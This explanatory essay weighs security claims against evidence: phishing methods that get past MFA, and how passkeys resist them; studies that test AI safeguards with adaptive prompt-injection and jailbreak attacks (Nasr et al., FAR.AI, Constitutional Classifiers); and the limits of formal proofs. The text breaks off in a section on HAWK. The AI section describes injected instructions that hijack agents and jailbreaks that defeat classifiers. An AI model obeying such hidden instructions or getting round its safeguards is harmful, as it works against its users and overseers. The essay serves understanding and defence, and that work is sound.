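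One of Aggarwal's figures is also hard to explain. The panel's statistics show a conversion rate of more than 100 percent from captured passwords to complete logins, which Aggarwal attributes to sessions that the service captured without a password. But 474 out of 1,032 is only 46 percent. The two rates may come from different dates or use different definitions of a complete login.

Blocking logins from unexpected places, an older defence, did little against BigBear because the service routed each victim's login through a home internet connection in the victim's own country. Changing the password afterwards isn't enough either, because a stolen session can remain valid after the change, so IntelFusions advises companies to revoke the victim's sessions as well. To prevent the theft, a company needs a login method that fails on a fake site even when the user is fooled, which passkeys were designed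 to do.

### Device-code phishing

Some attacks don't need a fake login page. A television or meeting-room screen lacks a convenient keyboard, so many services let the user log it in from a phone or computer. The screen shows a short code, the user enters it on the service's real website, and the service logs the screen in. This process relies on the code coming from the user's own device.

In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a login and tricks the victim into entering its code on the genuine Microsoft page. By entering the code, and passing MFA if Microsoft asks for it, the victim approves access for the attacker. Advice to check the web address doesn't help, because the address is correct.

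Criminals also sell this method as a service. The FBI warned about one such service, Kali365, in May 2026. *Meet Kali365* (Amir, 2026) describes a ready-made product, sold in tiers, that abuses this kind of login on Microsoft accounts. Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* points out that such kits let less skilled criminals carry out sophisticated attacks. A threat model that assumes only experts can carry out these attacks is therefore out of date.

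*Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Microsoft, September 2026) documents real break-ins that used this method. In one case, the attackers used a device code to obtain a token, then reused the token to get past MFA. Microsoft doesn't report how many victims there were or how often the attacks succeeded. It recommends blocking device-code logins unless a company has a specific need for them. Companies can rarely remove a weak assumption instead of guarding it, but they can here because device codes are meant for devices such as televisions, which most office workers never need to log in.

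### Why a passkey does not work on a fake site

After these attacks on codes and approval requests, advice has moved to passkeys, which people sometimes call "phish proof". If that means only that passkeys resist fake sites, the claim has much better support than the earlier claims about MFA.

When a user creates a passkey, their device generates two mathematically linked keys for that one website. The private key stays on the device or in the user's password manager. The website receives the public key, which can check signatures made with the private key but can't make them. The device also stores the website's domain, such as example.com, with the passkey. A login then goes as follows:

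1. The website sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser checks the domain of the page that made the request and allows only passkeys for that domain.
3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, none of which leaves the device.
4. The device signs a message containing the challenge and the page's address, as the browser recorded it.
5. The website checks the signature, the challenge and the address, and logs the user in only if all three are right.

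The device produces a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, (*d*, *o*, *c*)), where *k* is the private key, *d* the passkey's domain, *o* the page's address and *c* the challenge. The real site accepts *s* only if it is valid for those exact values, *d* and *o* are the site's own, and *c* is the challenge the site has just sent.

Now suppose the user is on a fake site that relays everything to the real one. The relay can pass on the real site's challenge, so step 1 succeeds. At step 2, the browser has no passkey for the fake domain, and it rejects a request from the fake page for the real site's passkey. The login stops before the user has anything to approve.

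Step 5 is a second barrier. Even if a faulty browser let the device sign the message, the message would contain the fake site's address, so the real site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address, because any change makes the signature invalid and a new signature requires the private key. Reusing an old signature wouldn't work either, because the next login has a different challenge.

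A six-digit code contains no information about where the user typed it, so the real site has no way to check whether the code came from its owner or from an attacker relaying it. Number matching has the same weakness. Codes and approval requests both rely on the user to notice that the site is fake. With a passkey, the browser compares the site's domain with the one the passkey was registered for, so even a victim who believes the fake site is real can't hand over a usable login.

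BigBear's operators added a script to their fake pages that makes the browser appear not to support passkeys or security keys. This suggests that their relay could not capture a passkey login, since they would otherwise have had little reason to write the script.

Like the proofs discussed later, this guarantee covers only attackers who fit its assumptions. The browser must report the address truthfully, which malware on the user's computer could prevent. The private key must stay secret, the website must carry out its checks, and the attacker must not control the website's real domain. These assumptions are modest and usually true when the attack uses a fake site on a different domain.

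### Ways round a passkey

A passkey is only one way into an account. If the account also accepts a text-message code, an attacker can ignore the passkey and go after the code. Adding a strong login method therefore doesn't make an account harder to break into unless the owner also removes the weaker ones, although the owner will need them less often.

BigBear's script exploited this. When the passkey or security key seemed unavailable, the victim had to choose another method, such as a text-message code or an authenticator app, and the relay could capture the resulting session. The attack didn't need to break the passkey, because the victim never used it. Aggarwal doesn't report how many of the 474 complete logins belonged to people who had a passkey or security key, so we don't know how often this method worked.

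Lee and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2019, before passkeys were widely known. Ten of the websites they studied recommended a secure login method but suggested an insecure one as a backup. Seven enrolled users in text-message codes without telling them, including some who had deliberately chosen a stronger method. A user of such a site could have followed the best available advice and still been vulnerable to a SIM swap.

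IntelFusions rightly concludes from BigBear that companies should require phishing-resistant login and remove the alternatives. But the alternatives exist mainly for employees who lose their only device, and those employees would no longer be able to log in. Giving people two passkeys on separate devices can reduce the problem, but companies still need a procedure for someone who has lost both.

#### Enrolment

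A passkey proves that a login comes from the device that was registered, so it can be no more trustworthy than the check made at registration. Since May 2026, Microsoft has tracked break-ins that often begin with a call or text message to an employee's personal phone. The attacker poses as the company's IT help desk, says the employee must urgently update a passkey or another login setting, and provides a link to a convincing imitation of a Microsoft login page.

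Microsoft found that attackers often used a story about registering a passkey as a pretext for adversary-in-the-middle phishing or for getting the victim to enter a device code. In one case, Microsoft's timeline shows a login from an unmanaged device, with MFA completed one minute later. By the third minute, the session had reached the pages for managing the account and its login methods. From the eleventh minute to the fiftieth, it requested access to the company's shared documents and email.

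The attackers then registered a login method of their own, such as a phone number or an authenticator app. In another case they passed MFA with an app they had apparently registered days before. Here the MFA system worked as designed, but the attackers controlled the second proof of identity, so a log that recorded only whether MFA had succeeded would show nothing wrong.

The pretext was well timed. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* says that since May 2026 Microsoft has let administrators prompt employees to create passkeys when they log in, and that these prompts are sometimes on by default. An employee who had just seen a genuine prompt would have less reason to doubt a caller who mentioned one. Okta, which sells login services to companies, says it had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts. This is only weak evidence that the attack was failing,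 because the attackers' software didn't handle logins that Microsoft passes on to Okta, so Okta was poorly placed to see successful attacks.

Microsoft advises companies to require a phishing-resistant login, and either a managed device or a known location, before anyone can add a new login method. An attacker with a stolen session would then fail the check when trying to register a phone. The rule can't cover new employees, who don't yet have a passkey to approve their first one. The company has to verify them another way for that first registration, perhaps by checking their identity in person.

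#### Account recovery

Someone who has lost every passkey is in much the same position as a new employee, except that an attacker can pretend to be that person at any time. If the help desk will reset an account for a caller who knows a few personal details, an attacker who knows them can get in. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness at the phone companies. Automated recovery can be just as weak. A website that sends a recovery link by text message remains open to SIM swaps even if all its users have passkeys.

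Microsoft recommends a rigorous identity check before any help-desk reset, an alert after each one, and a verified channel through which employees can report unexpected requests. These measures depend on people following procedures under pressure, so they are far weaker than the guarantee a passkey gives against fake sites. After a company adopts passkeys, its help desk may become the easiest way in for attackers.

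#### Stolen sessions

A passkey protects the login, but after that the site relies on a session token. A fake site can't get a token from a passkey login, because the login never completes, but malware on the user's computer can copy the token afterwards. In Microsoft's data for 2025, this kind of theft was already far more common than relayed logins.

Aggarwal explains that Microsoft's session cookie works in an attacker's browser because it isn't tied to a particular device or location. BigBear could also renew stolen sessions automatically. Aggarwal says the service often captured both the cookie and a second kind of token, which can be used to obtain new sessions and typically lasts 90 days. An attacker could therefore keep access for months after a single login, unless somebody noticed and revoked it.

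Companies can limit the damage by accepting sessions only from devices they manage, asking for a new login before sensitive actions, and revoking every session after a suspected break-in. Microsoft recommends requiring a managed device for email and shared files. This doesn't stop every attack, because the browser on a managed device may still be infected.

The claim "A fake site on another domain can't use this passkey" is therefore close to absolute and has strong support. The claim "An account with a passkey can't be phished" is false whenever the account also accepts a weaker login method. Device-code phishing can compromise even an account that accepts only passkeys, because the victim uses the passkey normally on Microsoft's real site but approves a login for the attacker's device. "Phish proof" could mean either claim, and buyers are likely to assume the broader one.

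### What incident reports can show

An incident report can prove that an attack is possible and that someone is using it. One confirmed case refutes the claim that MFA stops all phishing. The details also show which assumption failed, which is often more useful to a defender than a success rate. Anyone who reads about BigBear's script can check whether their own accounts accept a weaker login method, without knowing how many of its victims had security keys.

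Incident reports rarely include the number of attempts, which is needed to estimate how often an attack succeeds. The 474 complete logins from BigBear's fake pages would mean a success rate of 2.4 percent if 20,000 people opened the pages, or 0.024 percent if two million did. CloudSEK's findings are compatible with both. The 2022 figure of 10,000 organisations counts targets but not successes. Combining it with the BigBear logins would not give a meaningful rate, because the two figures come from different campaigns.

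The public cases aren't a random sample either. CloudSEK saw BigBear's records because it got into the service's control panel, and a better-protected service might look quite different. Microsoft notes that a victim who opens the link on a personal phone may leave almost no evidence on company systems, so the employee's memory of a call is sometimes the only clue to how a break-in began. Successful attacks of this kind may never be counted. But security firms have little reason to report failed campaigns, which makes the published cases look more alarming than the average attempt.

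Repeated coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. eSecurity Planet and IntelFusions covered BigBear within days of each other in September 2026, but both relied on CloudSEK's findings. Their articles help explain the case but count as one observation, and an error in CloudSEK's figures would appear in both.

MFA is still worth using despite these attacks. In Microsoft's 2022 data, it kept attackers out of 98.56 percent of the accounts for which they had the right password, and the incidents since then don't show that this rate has fallen sharply. They do give reasons to expect it to fall for the weaker methods, as Weinert warned in 2019, because criminals can now rent tools they once had to build. The FBI still tells companies to enable MFA on every service where they can, particularly email, remote access and critical systems.

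The attackers' behaviour also suggests that MFA hinders them. If an account has only a password, anyone who knows it can log in at any time until the owner changes it. The attackers Microsoft tracked in 2026 had to research employees, phone them, run fake sites and capture a login as it happened. This gave them only temporary access, and they usually started by registering a second proof of their own. According to Microsoft, a company can end this access by resetting the password, revoking every session and removing the attacker's login method.

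## Tests of AI safeguards by attackers who adapt

When one-time codes made stolen passwords less useful, phishers changed their methods. People who attack AI systems also adapt, but many tests of AI safeguards leave this out. In these tests, the tester runs a fixed list of known attacks and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed or of attack goals that are achieved. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, watches how it responds and changes method to beat it. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates of at least 90 percent against ten of them.

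### What a fixed list can show

A fixed list of attacks takes little effort to run and tests every product in the same way. A bad result is also enough to show that safeguards are weak, even without testing by more skilled attackers. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) tried attacks that needed little skill on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak published for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

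A good result is much weaker evidence. The attacks on the list are public, so the developer may have trained the defence on them or on very similar ones. If someone tested MFA only with guessed passwords, it would get a nearly perfect score, but the test would not show that SIM swaps and relayed logins can get past it.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Some of the defences add instructions to what the model reads, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others filter inputs or outputs with a second program, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

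For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work, from four families. Three were automated. One used the model's internal numbers to improve an attack, one trained another language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and one repeatedly varied the most promising attempts. The fourth family was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

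The two defences that stayed below 90 percent also did poorly. PIGuard, a filter, failed in 71 percent of cases. With Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, the hijacked model did the attacker's task correctly more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as a model with no defence. Information about how a defence works can help the attacker. On one model, the search beat MELON, another defence with a hidden check, 76 percent of the time without that information and 95 percent of the time with it.

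The most striking drop concerns Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report success rates "as low as 1%" for old attacks and above 95 percent for their own search. The 1 percent is a best case, though, from Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. Results for two general-purpose models are less tidy:

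| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, old attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, old attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
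| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The figures come from 80 test cases in which an AI agent handles email, messages or travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions. The old attack is a standard one supplied with the test. The search could query the system up to 800 times per case.

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so even the vendor of a product that did nothing could have advertised an attack success rate of zero on that model. The adaptive search then succeeded in three out of four cases.

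Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard lowered it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on added instructions bring no improvement over an undefended model, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but is too strong a claim for GPT-5 Mini. Their expectation that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate is plausible but remains a forecast. The PIGuard filter reduced successful attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 percent.

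An attack success rate can measure the share of scenarios that anybody broke or the share of single attempts that worked, and the two differed widely in the contest. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search broke 69 percent of them. But most of the submissions from people failed, and on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting fewer than 1 percent worked. If strangers can attack a system as often as they like, its owner should care more about the share of scenarios broken. The comparison with the search is a little unfair, because the search ran once per scenario while many people tried. The best single participant to attempt all 29 scenarios broke 75 percent of them.

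The study doesn't show that every defence fails. It left out designs that make an agent fix its plan before it reads untrusted text, so that hidden instructions can't change which actions it takes. The attack could not have succeeded against these designs in most of the test cases. Nasr and colleagues say such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

### The same pattern with image classifiers

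Researchers who defend image classifiers went through this cycle years earlier. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues cite studies of this that include *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). These two papers and the one by Nasr and colleagues aren't independent opinions, since Carlini is an author of all three and Tramèr of all but the 2018 paper, but a working attack is convincing regardless of who found it.

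One kind of defence did make image classifiers more robust. Developers generated new attacks against the classifier throughout its training, and it learned to resist attacks of that kind. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not generalise in this way. It also did poorly in the 2025 study, where the three defences that trained language models on prepared examples failed 96 to 100 percent of the time.

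Adaptive testing is harder for language models than it was for image models. Programs that needed little computing power could break image defences far more reliably than any person could. The equivalent programs for language models are slow and need a lot of adjustment, and skilled people routinely outperform them. A developer therefore can't test a safeguard adaptively just by running a standard attack program. This may be why so many developers went back to testing with fixed lists of attacks, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

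### What it costs to break a safeguard

In the 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken at all. This is normal in cryptography, where a good cipher should hold against an attacker who knows its design and has every computer on the market. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors doesn't have that kind of security. They are right, but needing a cluster for a day would still deter many people.

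The study gives little evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Where the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the typical number from 58 to 110, which an automated attacker could still easily send.

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 gave the cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random and 500 assembled by an experienced tester, all from a toolkit of mostly public techniques. They first tested each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five areas of misuse. Jailbreaks that succeeded on at least half of an area's requests were tested on 24 more, and those that passed were tested on a final set of 72. The threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75 percent of the final set, or 54 requests.

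#### What "held" means

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". More exactly, none of the 1,500 jailbreaks worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any area. The models may still have complied with some requests, since a jailbreak that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in an area would not have counted against them.

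The mark of 75 may also be harder to reach than it looks, because a program graded the answers. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. If those error rates applied throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests for the program to score it at 75. The check used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and older Claude and GPT models, so nobody has measured the program's error rate on the two models that held up against the attacks.

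A bigger limit is that the leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but note that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for those models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed a fixed test, though it was far larger and more varied than the single standard attack that GPT-5 Mini resisted.

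The leaderboard is more conclusive about the models that failed. Of the 500 jailbreaks the experienced tester assembled, 385 (77 percent) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46 percent) were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

#### The price of a jailbreak

According to the announcement, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300", while a universal jailbreak for either of the others would probably cost more than $14,000 to find in this way. The low figures, $58 and $278, are averages over all the jailbreaks that random search found. Timm and colleagues also estimated that a careful attacker would spend between $102 and $206 for Grok, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, to find one universal jailbreak in a given area and confirm that it was reliable. "Under $300" is therefore true of Gemini only on the simpler measure. For cyberattacks with Grok, the price is $24 in the announcement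 and $206 for the careful attacker. Both measures rank the models in the same order, and both apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

Neither price applies to biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini, and the experienced tester found none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI nevertheless claims in its announcement that a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". If the attack is supposed to be a universal jailbreak, FAR.AI's data contradict this claim.

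The $14,000 figure is a rounded statistical lower bound (about $14,200) on the cost of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues give the same bound for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 on biology. They had no jailbreak from which to calculate a price, so the bound reflects the size of the test and can't show which of the three is strongest. The true cost could be far higher, or lower for someone who uses adaptive methods. A successful attack is easier to interpret because its cost is an upper limit for anyone with similar tools.

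Five days after the announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the safeguards of frontier models "are not robust", since researchers consistently find ways round them. This is compatible with the leaderboard's good results, because a model can withstand fixed attacks that take little effort and still fail against researchers who have time to adapt. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has nevertheless become more hopeful. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible.

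#### Results for newer models

The security company Gray Swan tests many of the models released since July. Its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. For requests about biological weapons, it was 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

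These numbers can't be placed on FAR.AI's scale, because Gray Swan counts single breaks and FAR.AI counted jailbreaks that work repeatedly. They also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, which improves their chances, and developers may close the accounts of people who keep trying.

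### Constitutional Classifiers: a limited claim and a public trial

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. One of their examples is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic began using with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. These are language models that read users' messages and the guarded model's answers, and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Before deploying them, Anthropic made a limited claim about a prototype and then invited the public to attack a guarded model.

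#### The private test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month test with 183 active participants. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It told participants how the system was built and which of their submitted answers had passed, so they could adapt. Participants sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six.

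The resulting claim was that, in over 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted information from "an early classifier-guarded LLM" in detail similar to an unguarded model's across most of the questions. This is much narrower than "unbreakable" because it specifies the outcome, the effort and the version, and one successful report would have refuted it. The figure of 3,000 hours is also cautious, since the central estimate was 4,720 and the range began at 3,242.

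However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable as a product. Harmful requests are much easier to block when a system refuses nearly half of everything. Sharma and colleagues disclose the 44 percent figure, but not in the abstract.

Sharma and colleagues also disclose that one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. A fault in the surrounding software had let participants see up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this report because the classifier had worked. That is fair for a claim about classifiers, but it would be a failure for a claim about the whole system, much as the 2019 SIM swap was a failure of the account and not of the Authenticator app.

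The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. By that standard the prototype had many gaps, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question at the half-detail level. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because they were worried about novices, who would need reliable help with many steps in a row. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process independently had a 60 percent chance of getting such an answer, all ten would succeed only 0.6 percent of the time, though attackers can retry a step that fails. The claim suits novices well, but Willison's objection is right about experts, who may need help with only one step.

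#### The public trial

Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added results for an improved version of the classifiers. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak", but expected any that got through to take far more effort to find.

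The public trial ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

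The trial used different questions from the private test, so the break doesn't contradict what Anthropic had claimed. But it does refute the broader conclusion many readers must have drawn, that nobody could find a universal jailbreak for this kind of system. If the trial had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported another test in which nobody found one. The 4.4 percent figure couldn't show whether a universal jailbreak existed, because it averages over thousands of prompts, and an attacker needs only one method that works.

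Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps. But real attackers don't have to stop after seven days. The announcement's warning held up well in the trial, since breaking the classifiers took thousands of hours of collective effort.

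#### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report tests of four versions, again by people whom Anthropic paid for successful attacks. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column counts those that got all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
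|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks they found for the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks of the four systems, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues present it as the most robust.

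A single jailbreak is weak evidence for ranking the systems. If the final system were no stronger than the version before it, and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about 48 percent of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would do so about 12 percent of the time. The evidence that the final system is more practical to run is much stronger. In a month of real traffic, it flagged only 0.05 percent of requests, compared with the 44 percent that the first prototype refused, and it needed far less computing power than the earlier versions.

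A footnote in the paper reports that paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, so it doesn't rule out that a similar team of outside experts would succeed against that system too.

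## What mathematical proofs of security cover

A mathematical proof of security can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. This makes a proof the best available basis for an absolute security claim. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the real system may differ from that description in ways an attacker can use.

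### What a proof adds to testing

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points for such tests, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the program always exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

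A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In *SoK*, a review of guarantees in software security, Böhme (2024) reports that such errors make up 80 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploit in practice.

No amount of testing could establish the same result. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. If a computer had tested a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, the number tested would have only 27 digits. A proof avoids this problem because its argument applies to every input. Suppose a program copies its input into 100 numbered places in memory. If the proof shows that the program starts at the first place, moves forward one place at a time and always stops after the hundredth, the program can't write outside those places, whatever the input contains.

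Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, for this project. Nobody could read that much, but nobody has to, because a checking program confirms every step. Readers need to understand only the statement at the end. For one library, it amounts to this: when a single-threaded test program built from the library runs on the modelled system, no input under the size limit can make it crash with a memory error. ("Single-threaded" means that the program does one thing at a time.)

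This is a good absolute claim. It holds however skilled the person choosing the input is, and a single crashing input within the limits would refute it. It doesn't cover an application that uses other parts of the library, does several things at once or accepts larger files. So it would be false to say "Claude proved 123 libraries secure", even though the proofs are correct.

Most security proofs have the same general form:

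If *A* holds, then *P*(*M*, *x*) is true for every *x* in *X*.

Here *M* is the model of the system, *X* is the set of inputs or attackers, *P* is the security property, and *A* is the set of assumptions. A tester checks only a few members of *X*, but on the real system instead of *M*. A correct proof can still mislead if *M* leaves out something an attacker can use, *A* is false, or *P* isn't what users wanted.

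### When the model leaves something out

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that information in a small kernel called seL4 flows only where its security policy allows. The proof was 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with 8,700 lines of code.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in the design of most modern processors. When a program could continue in two ways, the processor guesses which one it will need and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stay in a small, fast memory called the cache. Suppose the discarded steps used a secret number from 0 to 255 to choose which of 256 memory locations to read. An attacker can then time a read of each location. The one already in the cache will be the fastest, and its position reveals the secret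 number.

Böhme explains that the confidentiality theorem proved for seL4 covered only "storage channels", which pass information through stored data. Spectre passes it through timing, so the theorem is still true, and Böhme's statement that Spectre violates the proved property is too strong. Spectre did refute the broader conclusion that programs running on seL4 cannot learn each other's secrets, which is what most people would take "proved confidentiality" to mean.

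A later version of *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) explains that proving the broader conclusion would require showing that the time the system takes does not depend on any secret. To state this precisely, the seL4 project would need one condition for steps the processor guesses wrongly, another for the use of the cache, and more for whatever shortcuts future processors use. A new processor could therefore make the guarantee out of date even if nobody changed the kernel.

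#### The Wi-Fi handshake

Something similar happened with WPA2, the standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack called KRACK that lets someone nearby read encrypted traffic without learning the key.

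The device starts using the key when it receives the third message, and then sends the fourth. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third one again. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter it uses to number data packets.

Resetting the counter is dangerous because the device combines the key with the counter to produce a string of bits, *K*, and encrypts a packet *p* by computing *c* = *p* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ flips each bit of *p* for which the matching bit of *K* is 1. After the reset, the device encrypts a second packet with the same *K*. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels *K* out:

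*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

If the attacker can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a standard web request, the second one follows immediately.

The 2005 proof was correct, since the key did stay secret. But its model ended once both sides had agreed on the key and did not cover when a device should install it.

#### Proofs about compiled programs

Proofs about a program's source code can also miss bugs that the compiler introduces when it translates the source into the instructions that run. Theorem's proofs avoid this by working on the compiled code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. He believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to finish as it runs under Linux.

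These proofs rely on fewer things working correctly, but they still use a model of the processor. Böhme gives the example of Zenbleed, a bug in some AMD processors that let one program read data from others on the same machine. A proof that assumes the processor follows its manual can't rule out a bug like that.

### When the proof rests on an unproved assumption

Security proofs in cryptography usually work by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem quickly. If the problem is hard, the scheme is secure. But nobody has proved that the problems in use are hard, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a long-open question in computer science. Cryptographers believe the problems are hard because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. The conclusion is only as strong as that record of failed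 attempts, which is the same kind of evidence a developer has when testers find no jailbreak.

#### HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Leo Ducas as one of HAWK's designers. They meant it to withstand quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards.

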